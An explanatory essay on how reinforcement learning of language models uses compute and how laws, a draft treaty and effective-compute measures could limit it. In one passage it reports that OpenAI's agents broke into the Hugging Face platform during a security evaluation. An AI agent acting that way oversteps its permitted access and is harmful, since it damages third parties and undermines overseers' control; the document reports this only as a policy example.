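# What to limit in the reinforcement learning of AI models: operations, environments, verifiers or effective compute

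## How reinforcement learning uses computation, tasks and graders

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that the behaviour behind high scores becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that RL teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also credits RL with models' ability to reason at length before answering and to work as agents that use tools. Anyone who wants to slow or supervise AI development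 therefore has a reason to limit RL, and to do so must decide what to count.

The most obvious quantity to limit is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. At least one law already uses the total for a training run. In RL, though, this total is only loosely related to how much the model learns, because the model produces its own training material and some of it turns out to be useless.

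### One training step on a coding task

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing bugs. The developer takes a public software project as it was before someone fixed a known bug, and gives the model the files, a description of the bug and tools for running commands. Automated tests then check the result. The task, files, tools and tests together make up an environment. The tests are the verifier, which is the program or model that grades an attempt.

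Building even one such environment takes care. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's LLM-Core team (2026) starts many of its environments from pull requests, which are changes programmers have proposed to a project. Where a known fix exists, the team checks the tests against it. Before the fix is applied, the tests for the bug must fail and the tests for the rest of the program must pass. Afterwards, all the tests must pass. The team repeats the check eight times and requires the same outcome each time, because tests that pass at random would make the model's rewards random too.

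Training on the task then goes as follows.

1. The model attempts the task several times, say eight. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model chooses its tokens partly by chance.
2. The verifier runs the tests on each rollout and gives a reward: 1 if they pass, 0 if they fail.
3. The training program compares the rewards within the group. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage.
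4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of rollout i with reward r_i is

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If one rollout of eight passes, the average reward is 0.125. *NGRPO* (2025) gives the resulting advantages as +2.47 for the successful rollout and −0.35 for each of the seven failures. Training therefore reinforces the rare success strongly and discourages each failure weakly. With seven passes and one failure the sizes swap, so the failure gets −2.47 and each success gets +0.35. In the basic form of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The tests can show that the bug is gone, but they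 can't identify which of a hundred edits and commands removed it.

A full training step does this for many tasks at once. Xiaomi's runs used 1,568 tasks per step with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts. Each rollout was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, so one step used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. For the larger of its two models, generating rollouts was 43.8% of the cost, updating the model was 43.5%, and grading was 12.7%. RL compute means all three together. Grading's share is that high because Xiaomi uses a second model as well as tests. This model reads the rollouts in a group and compares how well each one solved the problem.

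### Tasks that yield no learning

If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the rollouts contribute nothing to the update. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, notes that such a group still uses the computation of a full set of rollouts.

How often this happens depends on how hard the task is for this particular model. If the model passes with probability p, a group of G rollouts all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The expected number of rollouts for each group that carries any signal is then, as *Prism-GRPO* (2026) derives,

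G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G).

With groups of eight and a task that the model passes half the time, the formula gives just over 8, so almost nothing is wasted. At a pass rate of 10% or 90% it gives 14, or 1.76 times the minimum. At 1% it gives about 104, so the model could in principle learn from a task that hard, but it would take about thirteen times the minimum computation.

Developers avoid this waste in several ways. Xiaomi drops groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail. *ReToolSQL* draws twelve times as many candidate tasks as it needs, tries each of them, and keeps the groups with mixed results. Khatri and colleagues stop reusing a task once the model passes it at least 90% of the time. Some of these methods also make published figures hard to compare. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that when a developer keeps sampling until a group contains both outcomes,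 the reported "steps" usually count only updates, although there may be five times as many rounds of sampling. A limit on training steps would then leave most of the sampling uncounted.

Changing the grader can also reduce the number of rollouts needed. *Prism-GRPO*, which trains robot-control models, adds a finer quality score to the plain pass or fail, so exact ties disappear and every group of eight rollouts carries some signal. For a task with a 10% pass rate, a useful group then takes 8 rollouts instead of 14, about 43% fewer, with the same model and task. The comparison is not quite like for like, because in groups that would otherwise have tied, the model is rewarded for quality, which only indirectly teaches it to pass.

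### What a limit could act on

Operations are only one of the inputs to reinforcement learning. The environments, verifiers, algorithm, starting model and domain also affect how much a model improves from a given number of operations.

The environments determine what the model practises and whether the tasks are at a useful level of difficulty. Developers need harder tasks as the model improves, because a task it fails half the time in one month may be one it always passes in the next. The verifiers determine which behaviour counts as success, and a faulty verifier rewards the wrong behaviour just as efficiently. The algorithm determines how rewards become updates, including which groups to discard.

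The starting model matters because p depends on both the model and the task. A model that never fixes the bug in the coding task above learns nothing from it, however many operations its developer uses, while a model that fixes it once in eight tries starts learning immediately. Last, a rule could restrict RL in one domain, such as mathematics, software or cybersecurity, and leave most RL alone. This would work well if skills stayed in the domain where a developer trained them and badly if they spread to others.

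A limit on any of these quantities can be a cap, a trigger or a gate. A cap forbids going past an amount. Kaplan describes a voluntary cap that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. Laboratories would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss (how badly a model predicts unseen text before RL) and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a stated standard. A trigger allows training past an amount but imposes duties on the developer from that point. California's law SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOPs of training as a trigger. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it backed the bill, and since June 2026 has recommended lowering it to 10^25. A gate requires permission before a kind of training begins.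 A rule requiring developers to get a licence before any RL on breaking into computer systems, even a small run, would be a gate.

The choice of form affects how good the measurement has to be. A trigger set too low makes some developers write unnecessary reports. A cap set too low stops harmless work, and one set too high stops nothing, so a cap needs a quantity that tracks capability fairly closely. A gate doesn't need a quantity, but it does need a definition of the restricted training that developers and officials will interpret the same way.

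### The compute-performance curve

For a single training run, the relation between computation and results can be quite regular. Khatri and colleagues, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), fitted this curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute spent so far, and R(C) is the score the model has reached, measured as the fraction of attempts that succeed on tasks held back from training. The other four letters are fixed numbers that describe the run:

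- R0 is the starting score, before RL has had any effect.
- A is the ceiling, the score that the curve approaches but does not pass however much compute the developer adds.
- Cmid is the midpoint, the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A. A smaller Cmid means faster progress.
- B is the steepness. With a large B most of the gain comes in a narrow band around the midpoint, and with a small B it is spread over a wide range.

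In an invented example, a training run has a starting score of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. Its score is 0.28 after 500 hours, 0.40 after 1,000, 0.52 after 2,000 and 0.58 after 4,000. Doubling again to 8,000 hours adds less than 0.02. A cap of 500 hours would therefore keep the score far below its ceiling, while a cap of 4,000 would barely reduce it.

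If the developer then finds a method with a ceiling of 0.70 and the other values stay the same, the new run scores 0.60 after 2,000 hours, which the old run would never reach with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices of method change the ceiling, while others mainly affect how fast a run approaches it. Their curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, so a new starting model or a new set of environments means a new curve. A limit on operations caps C but leaves the developer free to improve the other four numbers.

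The score in the formula is also narrow, because it measures success only on tasks like those the model trained on. A high score does not necessarily mean that the model has become more capable in general.

### How large the stage is

RL at first used little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For DeepSeek-R1, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5%. Khatri and colleagues also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

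The most detailed measurements since then come from Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final RL run of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours, about 9% of the 1,050,287 used for pretraining. Generating rollouts took 68,500 of the RL hours, and the processors that update the model stood idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Across the whole family, including experiments and failed runs, RL took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of all compute excluding synthetic data generation. More than nine tenths of those RL hours went into development, which a limit on final runs alone would not have covered.

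Larger shares may be efficient. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of a fixed budget to spend on RL rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the upward trend is more informative than either percentage. The marketing agency Digital Applied reports in *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed spending more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. This is a second-hand account of one company, but it suggests that a share of 5 or 9% is not a natural upper bound.

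RL's share of GPU-hours also overstates its share of FLOPs, because generating text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. The research group Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15 to 35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a GPU-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining, and Olmo's 9% would shrink to about 4.5%.

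The leading laboratories mostly keep these numbers secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said, as IT之家 reports, that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOPs to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that the total includes RL. The total does not separate RL from pretraining, which makes it a poor way to track RL while RL is a small share. Multiplying RL compute tenfold from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's proportions would raise the total by only about a third.

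## The case for limiting the number of operations

The argument for limiting operations is mainly practical. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, an outsider can check it against records of the chips used, and a legislature can write a limit into law without anyone having to judge what a model can do. Supporters know that two training runs with the same number of operations can improve models by different amounts, but they accept this because people can agree on the number.

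California put much the same reasoning into SB 53. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. The department must prefer definitions that are simple to use, that let a developer find out early whether the law applies, and that someone other than the developer can verify.

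A definition based on test results is hard to apply before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. SB 53 already covers any developer that has trained a frontier model or, as the National Law Review explains, has "initiated the training of" one. To apply that wording, a developer must be able to tell at the outset that the run will be big enough to qualify. An early estimate matters even more for a cap, since a developer who learns after training that it exceeded the cap already has the model.

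### Counting the operations in an RL run

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide RL compute into search, learning and reward:

C_total = C_search + C_learning + C_reward

Search means generating rollouts, reward means grading them, and learning means updating the model. A developer can estimate the number of operations in each from the model's parameter count, N, and the number of tokens it processes, D.

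When a model with N parameters reads or generates a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so processing D tokens takes about 2ND FLOPs. Updating the model on the same tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs. Running the model over the tokens again takes about 2ND, and working backwards through it to find how each parameter should change takes about 4ND.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters (N = 10^11) and its rollouts come to a trillion tokens (D = 10^12). At the 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step of Xiaomi's runs, that is 270 to 370 training steps. A judge model of the same size reads every rollout once. The operations are then:

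- rollouts: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23
- updates: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23
- judging: 2 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^23

The total is 10^24 FLOPs. A rule that counted only updates would put the same run at 6 × 10^23.

The gap between the two counts depends on how the developer trains. The table keeps the same model and the same trillion tokens of useful rollouts, and changes one thing at a time. Figures are in units of 10^23 FLOPs.

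| Training method | Rollouts | Updates | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rollout used once | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Automated tests instead of a judge model | 2 | 6 | about 0 | 8 |
| Half of all rollouts discarded after grading | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Every rollout used for two updates | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

These formulas are approximations. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters in use. The formulas also leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention adds relatively few operations for short texts, but RL rollouts can be very long. In a conventional 100-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240, attention over a rollout of 130,000 tokens roughly doubles the operations. Many newer models use forms of attention that need fewer operations,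 so a rule would need to specify how to count them.

Wilhelm and Kao applied their accounting to Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with budgets of around 10^16 FLOPs, and varied how they divided each budget. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their operations for updates when simple rules did the grading, and about 44% when a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the reasoning step by step.

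The formulas alone produce nearly the same percentages, so this is not necessarily a discovery about the best way to train. With constants of 2 and 6, and the reduction in compute of up to 15% that Wilhelm and Kao allow for their method of updating, updates take 72% of the budget for a 3-billion-parameter model trained without a judge and 43% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The update share falls because the judge takes up part of the budget. Wilhelm and Kao warn against reading the lower share as a sign that training with a judge needs less learning.

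Grading can take a large share of a run's operations. By the same arithmetic, the reward model accounts for about 40% of all operations in that run, because it is more than twice the size of the model in training. A limit that left out grading would miss those operations. The experiment provides less evidence on whether the way a budget is divided changes the result. The best runs under five different graders scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on two mathematics tests, a spread well within chance variation for 500 questions.

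Developers could also undercount operations when they use LoRA, the method of updating that takes less compute. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, but each update still has to pass through the whole model. Wilhelm and Kao assume that it takes at least 85% of the usual operations. If the added parameters were 1% of the total and a developer put only those into the 6ND formula, the reported figure for updates would be about one eighty-fifth of the true one.

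### Discarded rollouts, failed runs and synthetic data

Counting operations is easier than deciding which ones belong to a run. Discarded rollouts are the clearest case for inclusion, because the developer had to generate them to find the useful ones. If a developer generated twelve tokens for each one it kept, matching the twelvefold surplus of candidate tasks in *ReToolSQL*, rollouts in the worked example would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOPs, four times as many as the updates. A limit on updates alone would therefore exclude most of the run's operations.

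It is less clear whether a limit should count failed runs. They leave nothing in the final model's parameters, so there is little reason for a rule about how a particular model was trained to count them. But they teach the developer what works, so a rule meant to slow research would have to include them. The choice makes a big difference in practice. For Olmo 3, development took more than nine tenths of the RL hours.

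A limit can include failed runs if it covers a company's total computation rather than each run separately. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the computation it uses, with an entry for every job, and publish the share that goes to improving capabilities. In their illustration, slowing down means cutting that share from 66% to 20%. Experiments and abandoned runs would count in full. However, someone would have to judge which work improves capabilities, which a plain count of operations doesn't require.

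When a model is trained on synthetic data, many of the operations may take place in the model that writes the data. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer then trains a 100-billion-parameter model on them. Writing the solutions takes 2 × 10^23 FLOPs and training on them takes 6 × 10^22, so counting only the smaller model's training misses more than three quarters of the operations. Including the operations used to train the larger model would raise the total much further. But if the larger model writes data for fifty others, adding its whole training to each one's total counts the same operations fifty times.

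### Estimating operations from the hardware

The second way to estimate a run doesn't require any knowledge of the model:

FLOPs = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice.

A run of 10^24 FLOPs is hard to hide. On chips with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, at 10% utilisation, it takes about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for nearly twelve days. Using that many chips leaves purchase records, electricity bills and scheduling logs. An inspector could estimate the number of operations from those records, compare it with an estimate from the developer's token counts, and ask about any large gap.

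Utilisation is the least certain input to a hardware-based estimate, especially in RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training took 100,000 chip-hours on H800s, which have a peak of about 10^15 FLOPs per second. At full speed, that would come to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Epoch AI assumes that RL runs at 5 to 20% of peak, which gives a range of 1.8 × 10^22 to 7.2 × 10^22. The developer can narrow this fourfold range by measuring its own utilisation, but an outsider who knows only the chip-hours cannot. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models accept estimates based on either hardware or model size, as long as the developer believes they are accurate to within 30%.

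Rollouts also account for a larger share of chip-hours than of operations. Generating them took 71% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final RL run. By the formulas above, generation would account for a quarter of the operations if each rollout were used once and no judge model read them. It is slow for its number of operations because the model produces tokens one after another. A limit on chip-hours would therefore mainly restrict rollouts, while a limit on operations would mainly restrict updates.

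Peak speed also depends on the number format. Chips usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In a reply to backslashN's forum post, Vladimir Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations without adjusting for format, so the same total corresponds to different amounts of hardware depending on which format the developer uses in training.

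A hardware count also has to cover all the chips used in training. Developers often generate rollouts on one group of chips, update the model on a second and run the judge on a third. If the judge is another company's model, rented over the internet, its chips do not appear in the developer's records.

### How laws and a proposed treaty count RL

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) or other material modification. The definition does not specify whether the "computing power" used for RL includes discarded rollouts or a judge model. The law's heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

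The law sets no separate threshold for RL. A developer whose pretraining took 5 × 10^25 FLOPs could add fifty times the RL of the worked example before exceeding the trigger. The law also requires nothing from companies that rent out chips. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would also have covered compute providers. Compute providers therefore hold some of the hardware records that make operations attractive to count, but have no duty to report them.

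The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOPs. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, this total includes computation for all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL is also such an activity. Because the European count explicitly includes synthetic data generation, it appears broader than the Californian one.

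The duties for such models have applied since August 2025. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so here too the law relies on estimates made in advance. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds. This lets officials deal with an unusually efficient model, but it brings back the judgement about capability that counting operations was supposed to avoid.

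The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that further train someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company itself becomes responsible as a provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This is a high threshold for RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% of its pretraining compute, so a company that did the same amount of RL on a downloaded model would stay far below the threshold.

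A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOPs and, separately, any post-training run above 10^23. Both caps are far below the Californian and European triggers. The separate post-training cap limits RL even when it is a small part of total training compute. It also covers a developer that only does RL on an existing model.

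For the largest permitted training run, the post-training cap is a tenth of the training cap, which would probably keep RL below the level a developer would choose. In the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best RL share for a model with 20 million parameters was 5% for small budgets and 32% for the largest. If larger models follow the same trend, the caps would restrict RL more than pretraining.

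With a cap this low, whether a run is legal can depend on which operations are counted. With 150 billion tokens of rollouts, the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would use 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for rollouts, another 3 × 10^22 for judging and 9 × 10^22 for updates. The total of 1.5 × 10^23 is over the cap, but the updates alone are under it. A treaty's text would have to specify which operations count, because each government would have a reason to prefer the method that favours its own developers.

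### Anthropic's disclosure and the proposal to lower the line

A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would miss the models it was meant to cover if most models near the frontier stay below it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this possibility soon after California passed SB 53. It pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below the threshold, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. It added that more efficient training could bring more capable and riskier models under the threshold too.

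Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models were below the 10^26-operation line, some of them far below it. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish said many recent gains had come from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish also said that reliance on the 10^26 line had left the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform, which is used for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

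McCandlish still supports counting operations and regards computation as an important basis for AI development. The proposal is to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, while also considering what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most other developers because it believes its training is more efficient than theirs. That is some reason to think the proposal is sincere, although Anthropic cannot check the comparison without its competitors' figures.

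David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection, made on November 30, that it would burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage. Sacks also said the threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOPs associated with leading models. According to figures Anthropic published four days later, most of the year's Claude models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten, so the hundredfold gap is a poor guide to which models it would cover. The worry about cost is more serious, but a revenue test like the one in SB 53 can exempt small companies from most duties at any threshold.

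A lower threshold will soon be out of date if developers need fewer operations each year for the same result, and changing it in California takes time. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are due to the legislature by January 1, 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), and the legislature then has to act on them. New laws there usually take effect the following January, and an urgency clause to speed this up needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028.

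A second California review could make the exact operations threshold less important. In November 2026, state officials published recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered in September. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Standards that apply to every company would not depend on a threshold number of operations, but a cap on self-improvement would still need its own quantity or definition.

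The disclosure is a bigger problem for treaties, because a cap has to hold against people trying to get around it. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, which would let developers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to use them dangerously. If strong models need fewer operations than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

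Nesov replies that Anthropic spoke of "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOPs and that methods developed since then could cut this to about a third. Building a model of that level would then still take around 10^26 FLOPs, a hundred times the training cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. These are one forum user's estimates, but they show why the disclosure undermines a trigger at 10^26 more than it undermines a much lower cap.

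Lowering the trigger to 10^25 would bring more models under the law but wouldn't make RL any easier to see. A developer whose pretraining took 5 × 10^24 FLOPs could still add five times the RL of the worked example before crossing the trigger. A rule that limits RL by its operations needs a separate count for RL and must specify whether that count includes rollouts and judges.

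## The case for limiting effective compute

Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by a factor for efficiency. The factor comes from a comparison with a fixed reference method. If the reference method needs 4 × 10^24 FLOPs to bring a model to some level of performance and a newer method needs 10^24, the newer method has a factor of 4, and its 10^24 operations count as 4 × 10^24. In symbols, for a result R,

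E(R) = C_ref(R) / C_new(R)

effective compute = C_new(R) × E(R)

where C_ref and C_new are the operations that the two methods need to reach R.

The argument for limiting effective compute is that a fixed limit on operations gets looser every year as methods improve, without anyone deciding to loosen it. Two open models released five months apart show how quickly this can happen. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the final training run of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek-V3, also a strong model, took 2.788 million on less powerful H800s. By the 6ND formula, Llama's run (405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens) used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, and DeepSeek's (37 billion parameters in use, 14.8 trillion tokens) used about 3.3 × 10^24. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between them. A threshold in effective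 compute, with Llama's method as the reference, would treat the two models much more alike.

Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. In RL, better data includes better environments and verifiers. A limit on effective compute would therefore allow fewer operations when a developer improved either one, whereas a limit on operations would stay the same.

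### How fast a fixed limit loosens

The most direct estimate for training comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and related each model's score to its training compute, F:

capability = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family by the same recipe at different sizes, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute rather than method. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

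Ho and colleagues' estimate of the yearly factor is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between the model families. The factor is about 4 with Llama 2's k and about 20 with Llama 3.1's, and they could not identify why the two differ. They also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because much of the compute behind them is used outside the final training run. For a developer that relies on distillation, a fixed limit could loosen faster than these figures suggest.

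Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates of efficiency progress and gets a lower figure of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the compute needed to run a model, because Tadepalli wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The other three concern training. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and Tadepalli finds that the rate of this progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips.

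Even the lower figure is high enough to weaken a fixed legal threshold. California's trigger of 10^26 operations took effect in January 2026. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer in January 2028 could achieve with 10^26 operations what would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 two years earlier. The trigger would then have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 to stay equally strict. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, it would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^25. The tenfold cut that Anthropic recommends would offset about 15 months of progress at the faster rate and two and a half years at the slower one.

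Anthropic's statements support the claim that algorithms are improving, but not a particular rate of improvement. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

Other estimates measure the price of using AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. But the price of using AI also depends on chip costs and profit margins, and a developer can lower it by training a small model for longer, which uses more training compute. It would therefore be a mistake to divide a training limit by 13 every year.

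Their data also raise a problem for any rule that assumes a constant rate. The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up, so the early drop may be weak evidence about training efficiency. But if training efficiency followed a similar pattern, a single yearly rate of adjustment would be too low for new capabilities and too high for old ones.

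*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower price decline. Across 3,208 models, quality-adjusted posted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens, which offset the lower price per token. Both results can be right because Zhu tracks prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model at each score.

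Cheaper hardware adds to the effect for a treaty that relies on watching large clusters of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year and puts the yearly improvement in hardware performance per dollar at 1.3-fold. The two kinds of gain multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) observed, so at these rates the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 3.9-fold a year. Inspectors would have to watch more chips each year, or start by watching far more than they needed to.

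### The efficiency factor for an RL run

These yearly figures describe whole models or pretraining. For RL, a developer can calculate the factor from the compute-performance curves of two methods. Solving the curve for C gives the compute needed to reach a score R:

C(R) = Cmid × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B)

The factor is the reference method's C(R) divided by the new method's. If the two methods share the same starting score, ceiling and steepness, the expression in brackets cancels and only the midpoints remain. With midpoints of 8,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours, the factor is 4 at every score. If the steepness differs as well, then

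E(R) = (8,000 / 2,000) × ((R − R0) / (A − R))^(1/B_ref − 1/B_new)

and the factor depends on the score at which someone measures it.

The table uses invented numbers. The reference method has a starting score of 0.20, a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 8,000 GPU-hours and a steepness of 2. All three new methods have a midpoint of 2,000. The first is otherwise identical to the reference, the second has a steepness of 1, and the third has a ceiling of 0.70.

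| Score | Reference method, GPU-hours | Factor: midpoint only | Factor: steepness of 1 | Factor: ceiling of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4,600 | 4 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.40 | 8,000 | 4 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 13,900 | 4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.58 | 34,900 | 4 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.65 | never | never reached | never reached | no finite value |

The less steep method is almost seven times as efficient as the reference at a score of 0.30 and slightly less efficient at 0.58. The method with the higher ceiling looks more efficient as the score rises, and above 0.60 it has no finite efficiency factor, because the reference method could not reach those scores with any amount of compute. In practice, Khatri and colleagues raised a fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer, so the new version has no finite efficiency factor relative to the old one at a score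 of 0.55.

By this definition, effective compute equals C_ref(R), the compute that the reference method would need for the same score, because multiplying C_new(R) by C_ref(R)/C_new(R) cancels C_new(R). Two runs that reach the same score therefore always have the same effective compute, however much compute each actually used. In the example, a cap of about 13,900 effective GPU-hours is a cap on the score at 0.50, expressed in GPU-hours.

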